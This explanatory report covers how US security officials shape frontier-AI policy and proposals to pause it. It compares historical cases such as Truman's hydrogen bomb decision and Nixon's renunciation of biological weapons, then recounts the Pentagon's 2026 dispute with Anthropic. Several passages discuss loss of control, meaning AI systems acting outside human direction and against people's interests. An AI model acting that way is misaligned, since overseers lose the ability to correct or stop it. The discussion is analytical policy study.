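# Intelligence and Military Leaders in National Decisions on Advanced AI and Proposals to Pause It

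## Who the security officials are and how they influence AI decisions

Intelligence agencies and armed forces take part in government decisions about artificial intelligence (AI). They warn political leaders about what the technology can do, buy and test it, and decide how much of what they learn stays secret. The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, which private companies build. Scientists, campaigners and some politicians have proposed slowing or halting their development. A government that took up the idea would rely heavily on its security establishment, meaning its intelligence agencies, armed forces, defence ministry and national security advisers, including retired officials. It would need them to judge how serious the danger was and to find out whether other countries were stopping too.

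Most of the public record is American, so the American offices need explaining first.

### The offices and their powers

The president alone has final decision-making authority in the executive branch, according to *The National Security Council*, a Congressional Research Service background report for Congress. Everyone else in the branch advises, carries out orders, or does both, while Congress controls funding and can pass laws.

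The National Security Council (NSC) is the meeting where the president hears that advice. It runs no military or intelligence operations. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Organization of the National Security Council* (2025), which Donald Trump signed that January, makes the president its chair. The voting members include the vice president and the secretaries of state, defence, treasury and energy. The country's top intelligence official and top military officer attend as non-voting advisers.

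Lacking a vote matters more one level down, in the Principals Committee, where cabinet officials try to settle questions before they reach the president. Only voting attendees may propose agenda items there, and an unresolved question goes up to the full council only if at least one of them formally objects. An intelligence chief who thinks a model is dangerous can therefore argue the point in a meeting but, unlike the defence secretary, cannot propose it as an agenda item or send a dispute up to the president.

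*Scoop* (Axios, 2025) described a May 2025 plan to cut the National Security Council's staff of 350 by about half and move many of its powers to the State and Defense departments. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Trump was relying on a handful of cabinet members and envoys rather than on the council's recommendations. Under this arrangement, personal access to the president probably gives an official more influence than a seat on the council.

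The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) heads the 18 organisations of the American intelligence community. Congress created the post in 2004, after the September 11 attacks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)* (2024), the director sets priorities for what the agencies collect and analyse, manages the larger of the two intelligence budgets ($76.5 billion in fiscal 2024), and oversees the office that produces the President's Daily Brief. The director is also the president's principal adviser on intelligence and works under the president's "authority, direction, and control", in the words of the statute on govinfo, the government's publishing site. Jay Clayton holds the job in late 2026.

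The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects government systems. It belongs to the Pentagon but is also one of the DNI's 18 organisations, so its director answers to the defence secretary and takes intelligence priorities from the DNI. On its *Mission & Combat Support* page, the NSA says it also "enables computer network operations", which includes helping to hack. The agency therefore has conflicting interests in an AI model that is good at finding software flaws, because it could either repair each flaw or exploit it.

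The defence secretary runs the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, so recent orders use the title "Secretary of War". The secretary votes in the NSC, passes the president's orders to the forces, and controls what the forces buy. For AI, control over buying may be the largest of these powers.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff are the heads of the armed services, together with a chairman and vice chairman. They have no command over forces in combat. The Joint Chiefs' *Joint Staff Structure* explains that orders run from the president to the defence secretary, and then directly to the commanders of forces in the field. The chairman is the president's principal military adviser and must pass on the range of opinion among the chiefs, any of whom may also volunteer advice through the chairman. A campaigner who won over all the chiefs would have the support of some of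 the most respected advisers in Washington, but none of them could order a laboratory to stop its work.

### Five routes of influence

Security officials influence AI decisions most slowly through threat assessments, the intelligence agencies' formal accounts of what endangers the country. In its March *Annual Threat Assessment*, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) called China the most capable competitor in AI and wrote that American leadership brings a "first-mover advantage". These assessments don't recommend policy, but they shape how leaders understand their options. A president who has read for years that second place is dangerous will see a proposal to slow down as a proposal to let a rival take the lead.

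Advice to the head of government is more direct and much harder to trace from outside. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that in October 2026 Clayton took charge of broad domestic discussions of technology and economic policy while also running the intelligence agencies. This gave an official whose statutory job is to inform decisions a role in preparing them.

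Purchasing influences companies rather than presidents. In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One policy bars suppliers from keeping the ability to disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. A company that keeps the ability to shut off its system for uses it thinks are wrong therefore risks losing its government business. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. Purchasing is the quickest of the five routes because it doesn't need a new law.

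Technical testing gives influence to whoever sets the threshold. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the NSA's director decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to need special handling.

Classification, the power to make information secret, determines who can take part in the debate. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), complained that the NSA labels models using a classified benchmark that a company can neither see nor contest. There are good reasons for the secrecy, since a published hacking test would give foreign agencies a fair idea of what the NSA can do. But it also means that outside scientists cannot check the NSA's judgement, and neither can most of the legislators who might want to act on it. Safety measures can be secret too. Tucker (2026), in *As AI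 models break free, White House works with firms*, described the White House and AI companies working on such measures in August 2026 while lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

### Three kinds of access

News reports use the word "access" for three arrangements that have little in common.

An agency can buy a model and run it on classified networks, the closed systems that carry secret material. The Pentagon made agreements of this kind with AI companies in May 2026. The product is usually close to what the company already sells, and the disputes are about what the agency may do with it. The agency learns how well the model handles the agency's tasks, but not necessarily anything about how the company trained it or about the stronger model the company has not yet released.

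Pre-release access lets officials examine a model before the developer releases it. Under the June order, this access is voluntary and lasts for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. The order also allows for limits on what the government does with the model in that time. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed to several possible gaps: a major developer might decline, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the problem. Another gap is that the order's tests concern cyber capabilities, so a model could pass all of them and still be dangerous in some other way.

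A company can also tell officials what it has found. Suppose an unreleased model finds a way to break a cipher that both banks and armies use. Officials could learn of this without using the model, and cancelling a contract would not erase the knowledge. Someone would still have to decide who else to tell and how soon. Trump's order set up a clearinghouse to check flaws in particular programs and distribute repairs. That scheme is poorly suited to a discovery with no quick repair, and whether the government hears of such a discovery in time depends largely on the company.

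These arrangements push an agency in different directions. Officers who use a purchased model every day have a reason to want the next one soon, while testers see the models' failures. An official who has just learned of a broken cipher may want one line of research to stop immediately, even without a view on AI in general.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means that people use a working AI system to do harm. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Gabbard (2026), then the DNI, raised both with the Senate Intelligence Committee in March 2026 but gave more detail on misuse. She described an August 2025 case in which attackers used an AI tool to extort government bodies, health care providers, emergency services and religious institutions by threatening them over their data. She gave loss of control one sentence,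 on keeping humans in charge of machines that might act autonomously against Americans' interests, and cited no incident or estimate of likelihood. The U.S. Intelligence Community's written assessment is similar. It has one sentence on keeping humans in control and another on the risks of AI autonomy, and most of the rest covers military uses, chips and China.

Officials have considered loss of control and written about it. But misuse resembles work the agencies already do, with an attacker to identify and a target to defend, while loss of control involves no foreign adversary.

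The two worries also lead to different remedies. Restricting a powerful model to trusted agencies makes sense if the danger is hackers or terrorists, and an intelligence service can support that without giving anything up. But if the danger is that nobody can reliably control the model, a copy in a secure government building is still dangerous, possibly more so because of the work it would do there. Campaigners for a halt tend to stress loss of control because that worry also applies to the state's own systems.

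An official and a campaigner can agree that AI must stay under control but mean different things. In NSPM-11, "controllability" means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to what safety researchers mean. But the most concrete demand in the same passage is that no company be able to switch off the government's AI, which reflects a worry about control by suppliers.

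### Pauses, slowdowns and narrower restrictions

A pause halts AI development beyond some level or in some field, either for a set time or until conditions are met. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. Other proposals would halt the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. A slowdown deliberately reduces the pace of development without halting it. A restriction is any limit on development or release. Many restrictions are much narrower than a pause or slowdown, such as a condition on releasing one model or a rule about who may use it. For example, the Congressional Research Service mentions the administration's requirement that Anthropic, an American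 AI company, suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Each would ask something different of the security agencies.

| | Judging the danger | Watching rivals | Verifying compliance | Giving up a capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Name the level or field that is too dangerous, and the conditions for restarting | Learn quickly if anyone carries on in secret | Confirm that the forbidden work has stopped, at home and abroad | Do without better models for as long as the halt lasts |
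| Slowdown | Judge what pace is safe, and revise that as models change | Measure how fast rivals improve, as well as how good they are | Check a rate or a ceiling while permitted work goes on | Receive new models later |
| Narrower restriction | Test one model, or one kind of model, for a particular danger | Find out whether rivals already offer the same capability | Check who has access and whether safeguards work | Often nothing, if the agency keeps what the public loses |

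The American government has built something only for the bottom row. The top row conflicts with standing orders, because NSPM-11 directs agencies to give national security staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". A pause would require the president to reverse that instruction and the agencies to argue, or at least accept, that they are safer without the next model.

Watching rivals is a partial exception. In the same memorandum, Trump told the DNI to prioritise collecting and analysing foreign AI technology. The purpose is competitive, but much of the same knowledge would be useful under an agreement to stop. The largest models need advanced chips, and the U.S. Intelligence Community notes that only a few regions design and make them, so an agency could try to track the chips. Software improvements are much harder to see from outside, and a country that kept improving its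 methods on computers it already owned might leave little trace. Supporters and opponents of a pause disagree on several main points, including how confident an agency could be that a rival had stopped.

### How competition with China became the usual frame

American officials were thinking about AI as a contest before today's models existed. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an independent, 15-member body, to advise on what the technology meant for defence and security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. The members also included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which sold computing services to the government or hoped to sell more.

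China had announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the commission's final report, in March 2021, measured the United States against that goal. The commissioners warned that the country was unprepared and called for an "AI-ready" military by 2025, federal spending on non-defence AI research of $32 billion a year by 2026, and a lead of at least two generations over China in chipmaking. The message suited generals and members of Congress from both parties, who already knew how to respond to a rival with a deadline, which was to spend and buy faster. Five years later, the intelligence agencies' annual assessment still cited China's 2030 target as the reason for concern.

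The commissioners did consider restraint on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. This was the one field where a campaign for a ban was already under way. They declined to support a global ban, partly because they saw no reliable way to verify one and expected Russia and China to break any promise. They did favour one limit, which was that only human beings may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. They wrote that the United States should publicly affirm this and seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

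## Two earlier decisions on holding back a weapon: the hydrogen bomb and biological weapons

American presidents considered proposals to forgo a weapon long before anyone suggested banning autonomous ones. In January 1950 Harry Truman turned down a group of scientists who opposed developing the hydrogen bomb. In November 1969 Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep more of it than he did. The government has since declassified many papers on both decisions, including officials' secret advice to the two presidents.

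### The scientists' advice on the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years before most American officials had expected. Some of them wanted to respond by developing the "Super", a bomb in which an atomic explosion would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The Super then existed only as calculations, and nobody knew whether it would work.

Civilians considered the question first. The Atomic Energy Commission, the five-member board that ran the government's nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the advisory group. Eight of its nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October.

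None of the eight would endorse a high-priority programme. The General Advisory Committee (1949) put the chance of producing the weapon within five years at better than even, given a concerted effort. But it saw no way to settle whether a design worked short of building and exploding a bomb. If designers solved the ignition problem, they could make the bomb as large as a plane or ship could carry, because deuterium was cheap. The committee expected a weapon some hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, able to devastate hundreds of square miles. It could not tell whether the weapon would destroy a given area more cheaply than atomic bombs.

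They disagreed about what to promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the Super. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. They answered concerns about a Soviet Super by arguing that an American programme would not deter the Russians, and that if the Russians ever used such a bomb, the United States could retaliate to comparable effect with its large stock of atomic bombs.

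The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but wanted the commitment to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

The same report recommended studying how to produce more fissile material, the explosive in atomic bombs, and stepping up work on atomic weapons for tactical use. The scientists were offering the armed forces more atomic bombs in place of a hydrogen bomb, not proposing disarmament.

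In *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, David Lilienthal (1949), chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Truman in November that the commissioners had split three to two against building the hydrogen bomb for the time being. All five agreed that the Russians could probably develop one in about the same time as the United States, and that American instruments would probably detect the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test. They also agreed that by 1956 a hydrogen bomb programme might not let the United States destroy a much larger area than it could by making more atomic bombs.

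The two sides disagreed mostly about what restraint would achieve. Gordon Dean, in the minority, thought that announcing restraint would give the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly" and have no good effect on the Kremlin. He wanted to offer Moscow secret talks on international control first. Henry Smyth, in the majority, pointed out that a decision to hold back was easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed.

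### How Truman decided

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) sent the defence secretary a short memorandum on 23 November. They first concluded that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. They wanted the government to find out whether the bomb was feasible, and thought that it might deter war and would give commanders more options if war came. They wrote that these considerations "decisively outweigh" the possible social, psychological and moral objections, but did not discuss those objections. They added that American restraint would not stop other countries from developing the weapon.

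The six scientists in the majority had not relied on that. They claimed that the country could live with a Soviet Super because atomic bombs were enough to answer it, and the chiefs did not reply directly. Historians of the October meeting report that Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the scientists that the bomb's value would be mainly psychological. If so, the military's claims for the bomb grew considerably stronger in less than a month.

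Other supporters of the hydrogen bomb also wrote to Truman. Senator Brien McMahon, in *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman*, argued at great length against the opponents of a crash effort. The commissioners warned that McMahon's committee was likely to act on its own within weeks. The commission's other dissenter, Lewis Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, reminded the president that the atomic bomb had also once looked like an unprecedented weapon of mass destruction. Strauss added that in June 1945 some of the scientists now opposed to the hydrogen bomb had called thermonuclear reactions one of the most important subjects to study.

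Truman referred the question to a special committee of the National Security Council. Its members were Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defence Secretary Louis Johnson and Lilienthal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. Johnson wanted the bomb and Lilienthal didn't, which left the decision largely to Acheson. Acheson had listened to Oppenheimer and later asked a colleague how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

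In January, without waiting for the committee, Johnson took a second, longer paper from the Joint Chiefs straight to Truman, who told an aide that it made a lot of sense. On 31 January, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes, the committee's three members recommended that Truman go ahead with finding out whether the bomb would work. Lilienthal had signed the recommendation but began to explain his doubts. By participants' later accounts, Truman cut him short, asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and concluded from the answer that he had no choice.

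Truman's letter to Lilienthal that day, archived as *Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (1950), directed the commission to determine the weapon's technical feasibility, as the Joint Chiefs had requested in November. The commission and the Pentagon would jointly set the scale and pace of the work. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) presented the decision to the public as a continuation of existing work, announcing that the commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

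Few people had been able to object. The scientists had asked the government to declassify enough for a public statement about the bomb and its effects. The commissioners thought public discussion was unavoidable and desirable, and that it would reveal no secrets because the general principles were already so well known. The Joint Chiefs wanted every decision about the bomb classified at the highest level. Truman announced the decision but asked officials in his letter to release nothing further.

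In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, described a secret argument inside the government. The public knew of the bomb in November mainly because a senator had mentioned it on television. Most of Congress, the allied governments and nearly all of the country's scientists had no part in the decision. Even Oppenheimer's committee was not at the final meeting, where Lilienthal was the only one who shared its view.

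A feasibility study for a bomb that nobody could test without building was most of a development programme, so ordering one was less of a compromise than it sounded. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council strategy review that Truman also ordered on 31 January, quoted a warning that a programme to determine feasibility might prejudge "the more fundamental decisions" due later. The programme did prejudge them. On 10 March, after British police had arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs for passing atomic secrets to Moscow, Truman approved preparations for producing the bomb in quantity, although the strategy review did not reach him until April. That July, according to the Nuclear Museum, he wrote to Crawford Greenewalt, the president of the chemical company DuPont, which went on to build the reactors that supplied the programme.

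The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with some thermonuclear fuel in August 1953 and a more powerful two-stage bomb in November 1955. York judged that the scientists' advice had been basically correct. There is good evidence for their view that fission bombs could serve as substitutes, because the United States also exploded a fission bomb of about 500 kilotons in November 1952, more than thirty times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The hydrogen bomb designs that the scientists had doubted in 1949 did not work, and the idea that did work came in 1951.

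The hope that American restraint would set an example looks weaker. Andrei Sakharov, who began helping to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1948 and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken such restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. If he was right, holding back would not have prevented a Soviet hydrogen bomb. But it might have done the United States little harm, which was the majority's main strategic claim.

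Oppenheimer suffered a great deal for opposing the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the commission held a hearing on whether he was a security risk, and its lawyer questioned him about the 1949 advice. According to the transcript printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, the lawyer asked whether the majority had opposed only a crash programme, and Oppenheimer answered, "No. It opposed the program." The commission revoked his security clearance that June. His views on the bomb were only part of the case against him, but any adviser who later considered recommending restraint knew they had been used against him.

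### Nixon and biological weapons

By 1969 the United States had been working on biological weapons for more than 25 years. The Army held stocks of disease-causing agents and had tested how they spread over large areas of the Pacific. The Army was also in political trouble over chemical weapons, partly because thousands of sheep had died in Utah in 1968 after a nerve agent test nearby.

In April, the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed a review of the programmes. He was a civilian, a former congressman who had held the post for about three months. The National Security Archive, a private research institute that publishes declassified records, notes that he acted in anticipation of criticism of the programmes. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, agreed, and on 28 May the White House ordered a study of chemical and biological weapons.

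Laird kept a close watch on it. According to summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, he told his staff to stop using the abbreviation "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped two separate programmes together. He also asked to see the views of the different parts of his department and to be consulted while they wrote their papers. The Pentagon's contribution was late, and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October. Laird's involvement probably made it harder for the military staff's position to go to the White House as that of the whole department.

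Laird was willing to give up biological weapons while keeping chemical ones for retaliation. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep a biological option, including research on offensive weapons, partly to guard against a Soviet surprise.

The president's science advisers wanted to renounce the weapons and destroy the stocks. They doubted that a commander could rely on a weapon that depended on the weather, took days to work and might spread to friendly troops or civilians. Nixon's chief science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had signed the majority statement against the hydrogen bomb twenty years earlier. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, added that the United States already had nuclear weapons and had little to gain from showing that germ weapons worked, because they could become a cheap way for small countries to kill on a large scale. Oppenheimer's majority had similarly written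 in 1949 that mankind would be better off without a demonstration that the Super was feasible.

The National Security Council met on 18 November. According to the State Department's summary, the meeting focused on chemical weapons, which suggests that few of those present were still arguing to keep biological weapons. Nixon announced his decision on 25 November.

The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which Kissinger signed that day, committed the country to renounce all biological warfare, lethal or incapacitating. It limited the programme to defensive research and required Laird to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. The government would also support the aims of a British draft treaty banning biological warfare. However, the armed forces could still hold chemical weapons for retaliation, and the limits did not apply to tear gas and herbicides,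 which they were using in Vietnam.

Nixon spoke publicly of "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", but in private he seems to have been thinking about deterrence. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the country would never use germs, and that if anybody used them on Americans, "we'll nuke 'em." Nixon accepted the argument that Truman had passed over, that the existing nuclear arsenal made another weapon unnecessary.

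The order left two gaps. The first was that researchers could still study offensive aspects of biological agents where they needed to know what to defend against, and a laboratory doing that work can look much like one designing a weapon. The second was toxins, poisons that living things produce but that are not themselves alive. Officials disagreed about whether to class them as chemical or biological. Nixon renounced toxins too in February 1970, a decision that Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits to Meselson.

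The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) did not fully comply. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church revealed that the agency still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a few milligrams of cobra venom in a laboratory in Washington. This was a tiny amount by military standards, but the shellfish toxin could have killed many thousands of people. Richard Helms, who had been the CIA's director in 1970, testified that he had ordered the material destroyed. The committee found no sign that the White House had approved keeping it, and officials well below the director seem to have been responsible. Nixon had told the CIA to monitor other countries' biological programmes, but for five years nobody outside the agency noticed that it had kept toxins of its own.

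The Soviet Union committed a much larger violation. It joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which grew out of the British draft and opened for signature in 1972. The treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet government secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Officials blamed tainted meat until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the military was responsible.

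### Why the outcomes differed

Verification does not explain why Truman pursued the hydrogen bomb and Nixon gave up biological weapons. In 1949 American officials expected to detect a Soviet hydrogen bomb test, but Truman still went ahead with the bomb. In 1969 they had no reliable way to find a hidden germ laboratory, but Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. The later Soviet violation showed how weak verification had been, but it did not leave the United States defenceless, because Nixon had never based his decision on Soviet good behaviour.

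Officials' beliefs about what a rival could do with the weapon if the United States lacked it mattered much more. A hydrogen bomb did what an atomic bomb did on a vastly larger scale, so officials could easily imagine a Soviet leader using a monopoly to threaten Western Europe. Few people around Nixon imagined the Soviets using a lead in anthrax that way. The timing probably mattered too. Truman decided five months after the United States lost its atomic monopoly, which his advisers had expected to last for years. By 1969, each country had been able to destroy the other for well over a decade.

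In both cases, the proposed substitute was the existing nuclear stockpile. It would replace biological weapons, which were unreliable, with a weapon that commanders trusted. Forgoing the hydrogen bomb, however, meant asking commanders to accept the smaller of two similar weapons when the enemy might have the larger.

The defence secretaries also acted very differently. Johnson personally took the Joint Chiefs' paper to the president, while Laird asked for the review that ended the biological programme and shaped his department's part in it. A president can overrule the Joint Chiefs much more easily with the defence secretary's support, because senators and reporters can't then present the decision as the White House against the Pentagon. Laird acted partly to protect the chemical programme by separating it from the biological one, which was harder to defend.

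In 1963 John F. Kennedy dealt with military objections differently, by accepting the Joint Chiefs' conditions. He needed the Senate's consent to a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The Joint Chiefs had long resisted a ban on all testing, but that August they told senators that they could accept this narrower treaty on four conditions: a vigorous programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the air at short notice, and better means of detecting Soviet violations. Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief, said he would probably have opposed the treaty had the government not already signed it. Kennedy agreed to the conditions in writing, and on 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout from testing, but weapons development continued through underground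 tests, and the United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after the treaty came into force.

These decisions are evidence against the common assumption that it is always easier to stop a weapon before it exists. The hydrogen bomb was only a design when Truman approved it, while the biological weapons programme had laboratories, stocks and staff when Nixon closed it down. But two cases are very few to draw rules from, and several things changed at once between 1950 and 1969.

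### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Truman could have prevented an American hydrogen bomb by not ordering one. A 1946 law had given the government ownership of the country's fissile material and control over atomic weapons, so DuPont could build reactors for the programme but could not have made a bomb for itself. Nixon could likewise end the biological programme by instructing departments that answered to him. AI companies, by contrast, raise their own money and decide what to train. If a president does nothing, development continues. Stopping it would mean compelling private firms, probably with new legislation, so it would take more than persuading the president and the defence secretary, which was enough in 1969.

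Restraint on AI would also mean giving up much more civilian benefit than restraint on either weapon. The atomic energy commissioners agreed that the Super had no apparent peacetime use, and Oppenheimer's committee wanted the government to say so publicly. Nixon could end the biological weapons programme and still keep medical research, such as work on immunisation. An AI model that can find flaws in an enemy's software may also be the one a hospital or an accounting firm uses, so a halt to training would deny the next version to military and civilian users alike.

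Laird objected to the term "CBW" and insisted on treating chemical and biological weapons separately, so the military could lose biological weapons without losing chemical ones. Officials who would reject a general pause on AI might likewise accept a limit on one dangerous ability or one line of research, particularly if they kept what they already used. The test ban was approved on similar terms. But a general-purpose model is not divided into separate programmes, and a developer may not be able to remove one ability without weakening others.

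It is also unclear what the substitute would be. An older model could be good enough for some military tasks. In hacking, though, a somewhat better model may find weaknesses that its predecessor missed. A general who fears that China has the better model is in much the same position as the Joint Chiefs in 1949. NSPM-11's purchasing deadlines reflect that fear.

AI looks more like biological weapons than the hydrogen bomb when it comes to verification. A thermonuclear test releases radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away, while training a model leaves no comparable trace. Large computing centres are easier to find than germ laboratories, but someone would still have to find out what the computers were doing. A government that learned of a violation late might not have the safety margin that nuclear weapons gave Nixon.

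The two cases are least helpful on loss of control. In 1949 the Joint Chiefs argued that the bomb would be dangerous if only the Soviets had it, and they assumed that whoever owned the weapon would decide when it went off. A superintelligence that nobody could control would be dangerous in American hands too. Nixon's phrase about uncontrollable consequences comes closest to this concern, and it shows that a president can give such a reason for restraint. But he was giving up biological weapons, for which his defence secretary saw little use. In 1949 the commissioners told Truman that perhaps ten Supers might dangerously pollute the whole atmosphere, and he still went ahead. Neither decision shows whether such a warning would persuade a president to give up a technology that the armed forces badly want.

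The hydrogen bomb resembles AI more closely on the question of feasibility. Oppenheimer's committee saw no way to learn whether the Super would work except by building it, and AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. An order to train one more model to measure the danger could commit a government as firmly as Truman's order did. This lends some support to the argument that security officials turn warnings into races, although Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb began before Truman's decision.

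A debate about AI would be harder to keep secret, at least at first. Truman could confine the argument to a small circle because nearly everyone who understood the bomb worked for the government or had clearance from it. AI researchers mostly work for companies and universities, as did many of the academic cryptographers whom the NSA tried to restrain between 1977 and 1981. AI researchers can argue in public unless the government finds a way to stop them.

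The CIA's toxin illustrates a practical problem with any restriction that exempts the state. CIA officials hid a few grams of the poison for five years from a president who had ordered it destroyed. A trained AI model is a set of computer files, which are easier to copy than a toxin and take up less room. If the government ordered a company to delete a model that the intelligence agencies had already received, someone outside those agencies would need the authority to check that they had deleted their copies too.

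## The Pentagon, Anthropic and the power of a customer

Truman and Nixon made decisions about programmes that the government owned, whereas the Pentagon is a customer for AI. It can refuse to buy, but it has no obvious right to dictate what a company makes or the terms on which it sells. In early 2026 it tested the limits of its power as a customer in a dispute with Anthropic over two restrictions on the use of Claude, the company's AI model.

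### The contract and the two refused uses

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the facts. Judge Rita Lin wrote it after both sides had submitted evidence. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a version for national security work, Claude Gov. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top-secret projects. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

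Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two.

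Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would do little to limit them. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the Pentagon. The department held that the law and the chain of command should decide how American forces use a tool, and that a supplier should have no say. Michael also had a practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation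 could reasonably see it as a requirement to ask permission.

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. His new AI strategy required an "any lawful use" clause in every department contract for AI services, under a heading that favoured "Hard-Nosed Realism" over "Utopian Idealism". According to *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the strategy called for an "AI first" fighting force on a wartime footing and set new timelines for development. It also redefined "Responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to safe and ethical use, to include using models free of any supplier's policy that might limit lawful military applications. With the strategy in place, Michael could not easily have made an exception for Anthropic without weakening the rule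 for every other supplier.

### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier whose products might be open to sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening both to exclude Claude as a security risk and to compel its supply as essential to defence.

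Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, he posted that Anthropic was trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He announced the designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the American military could do any business with Anthropic.

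That last sentence was a far greater threat to the company than the loss of its contract, because Hegseth was trying to take away Anthropic's other customers as well as the Pentagon's own business. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it.

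The formal paperwork came afterwards and rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March. It warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Michael wrote that Anthropic had raised the risk by insisting on terms stricter than the law, asking for a role in approving operations, and using the press against the department while talks continued. Finally, he wrote, its leaders had questioned how the military was using Claude in an active operation.

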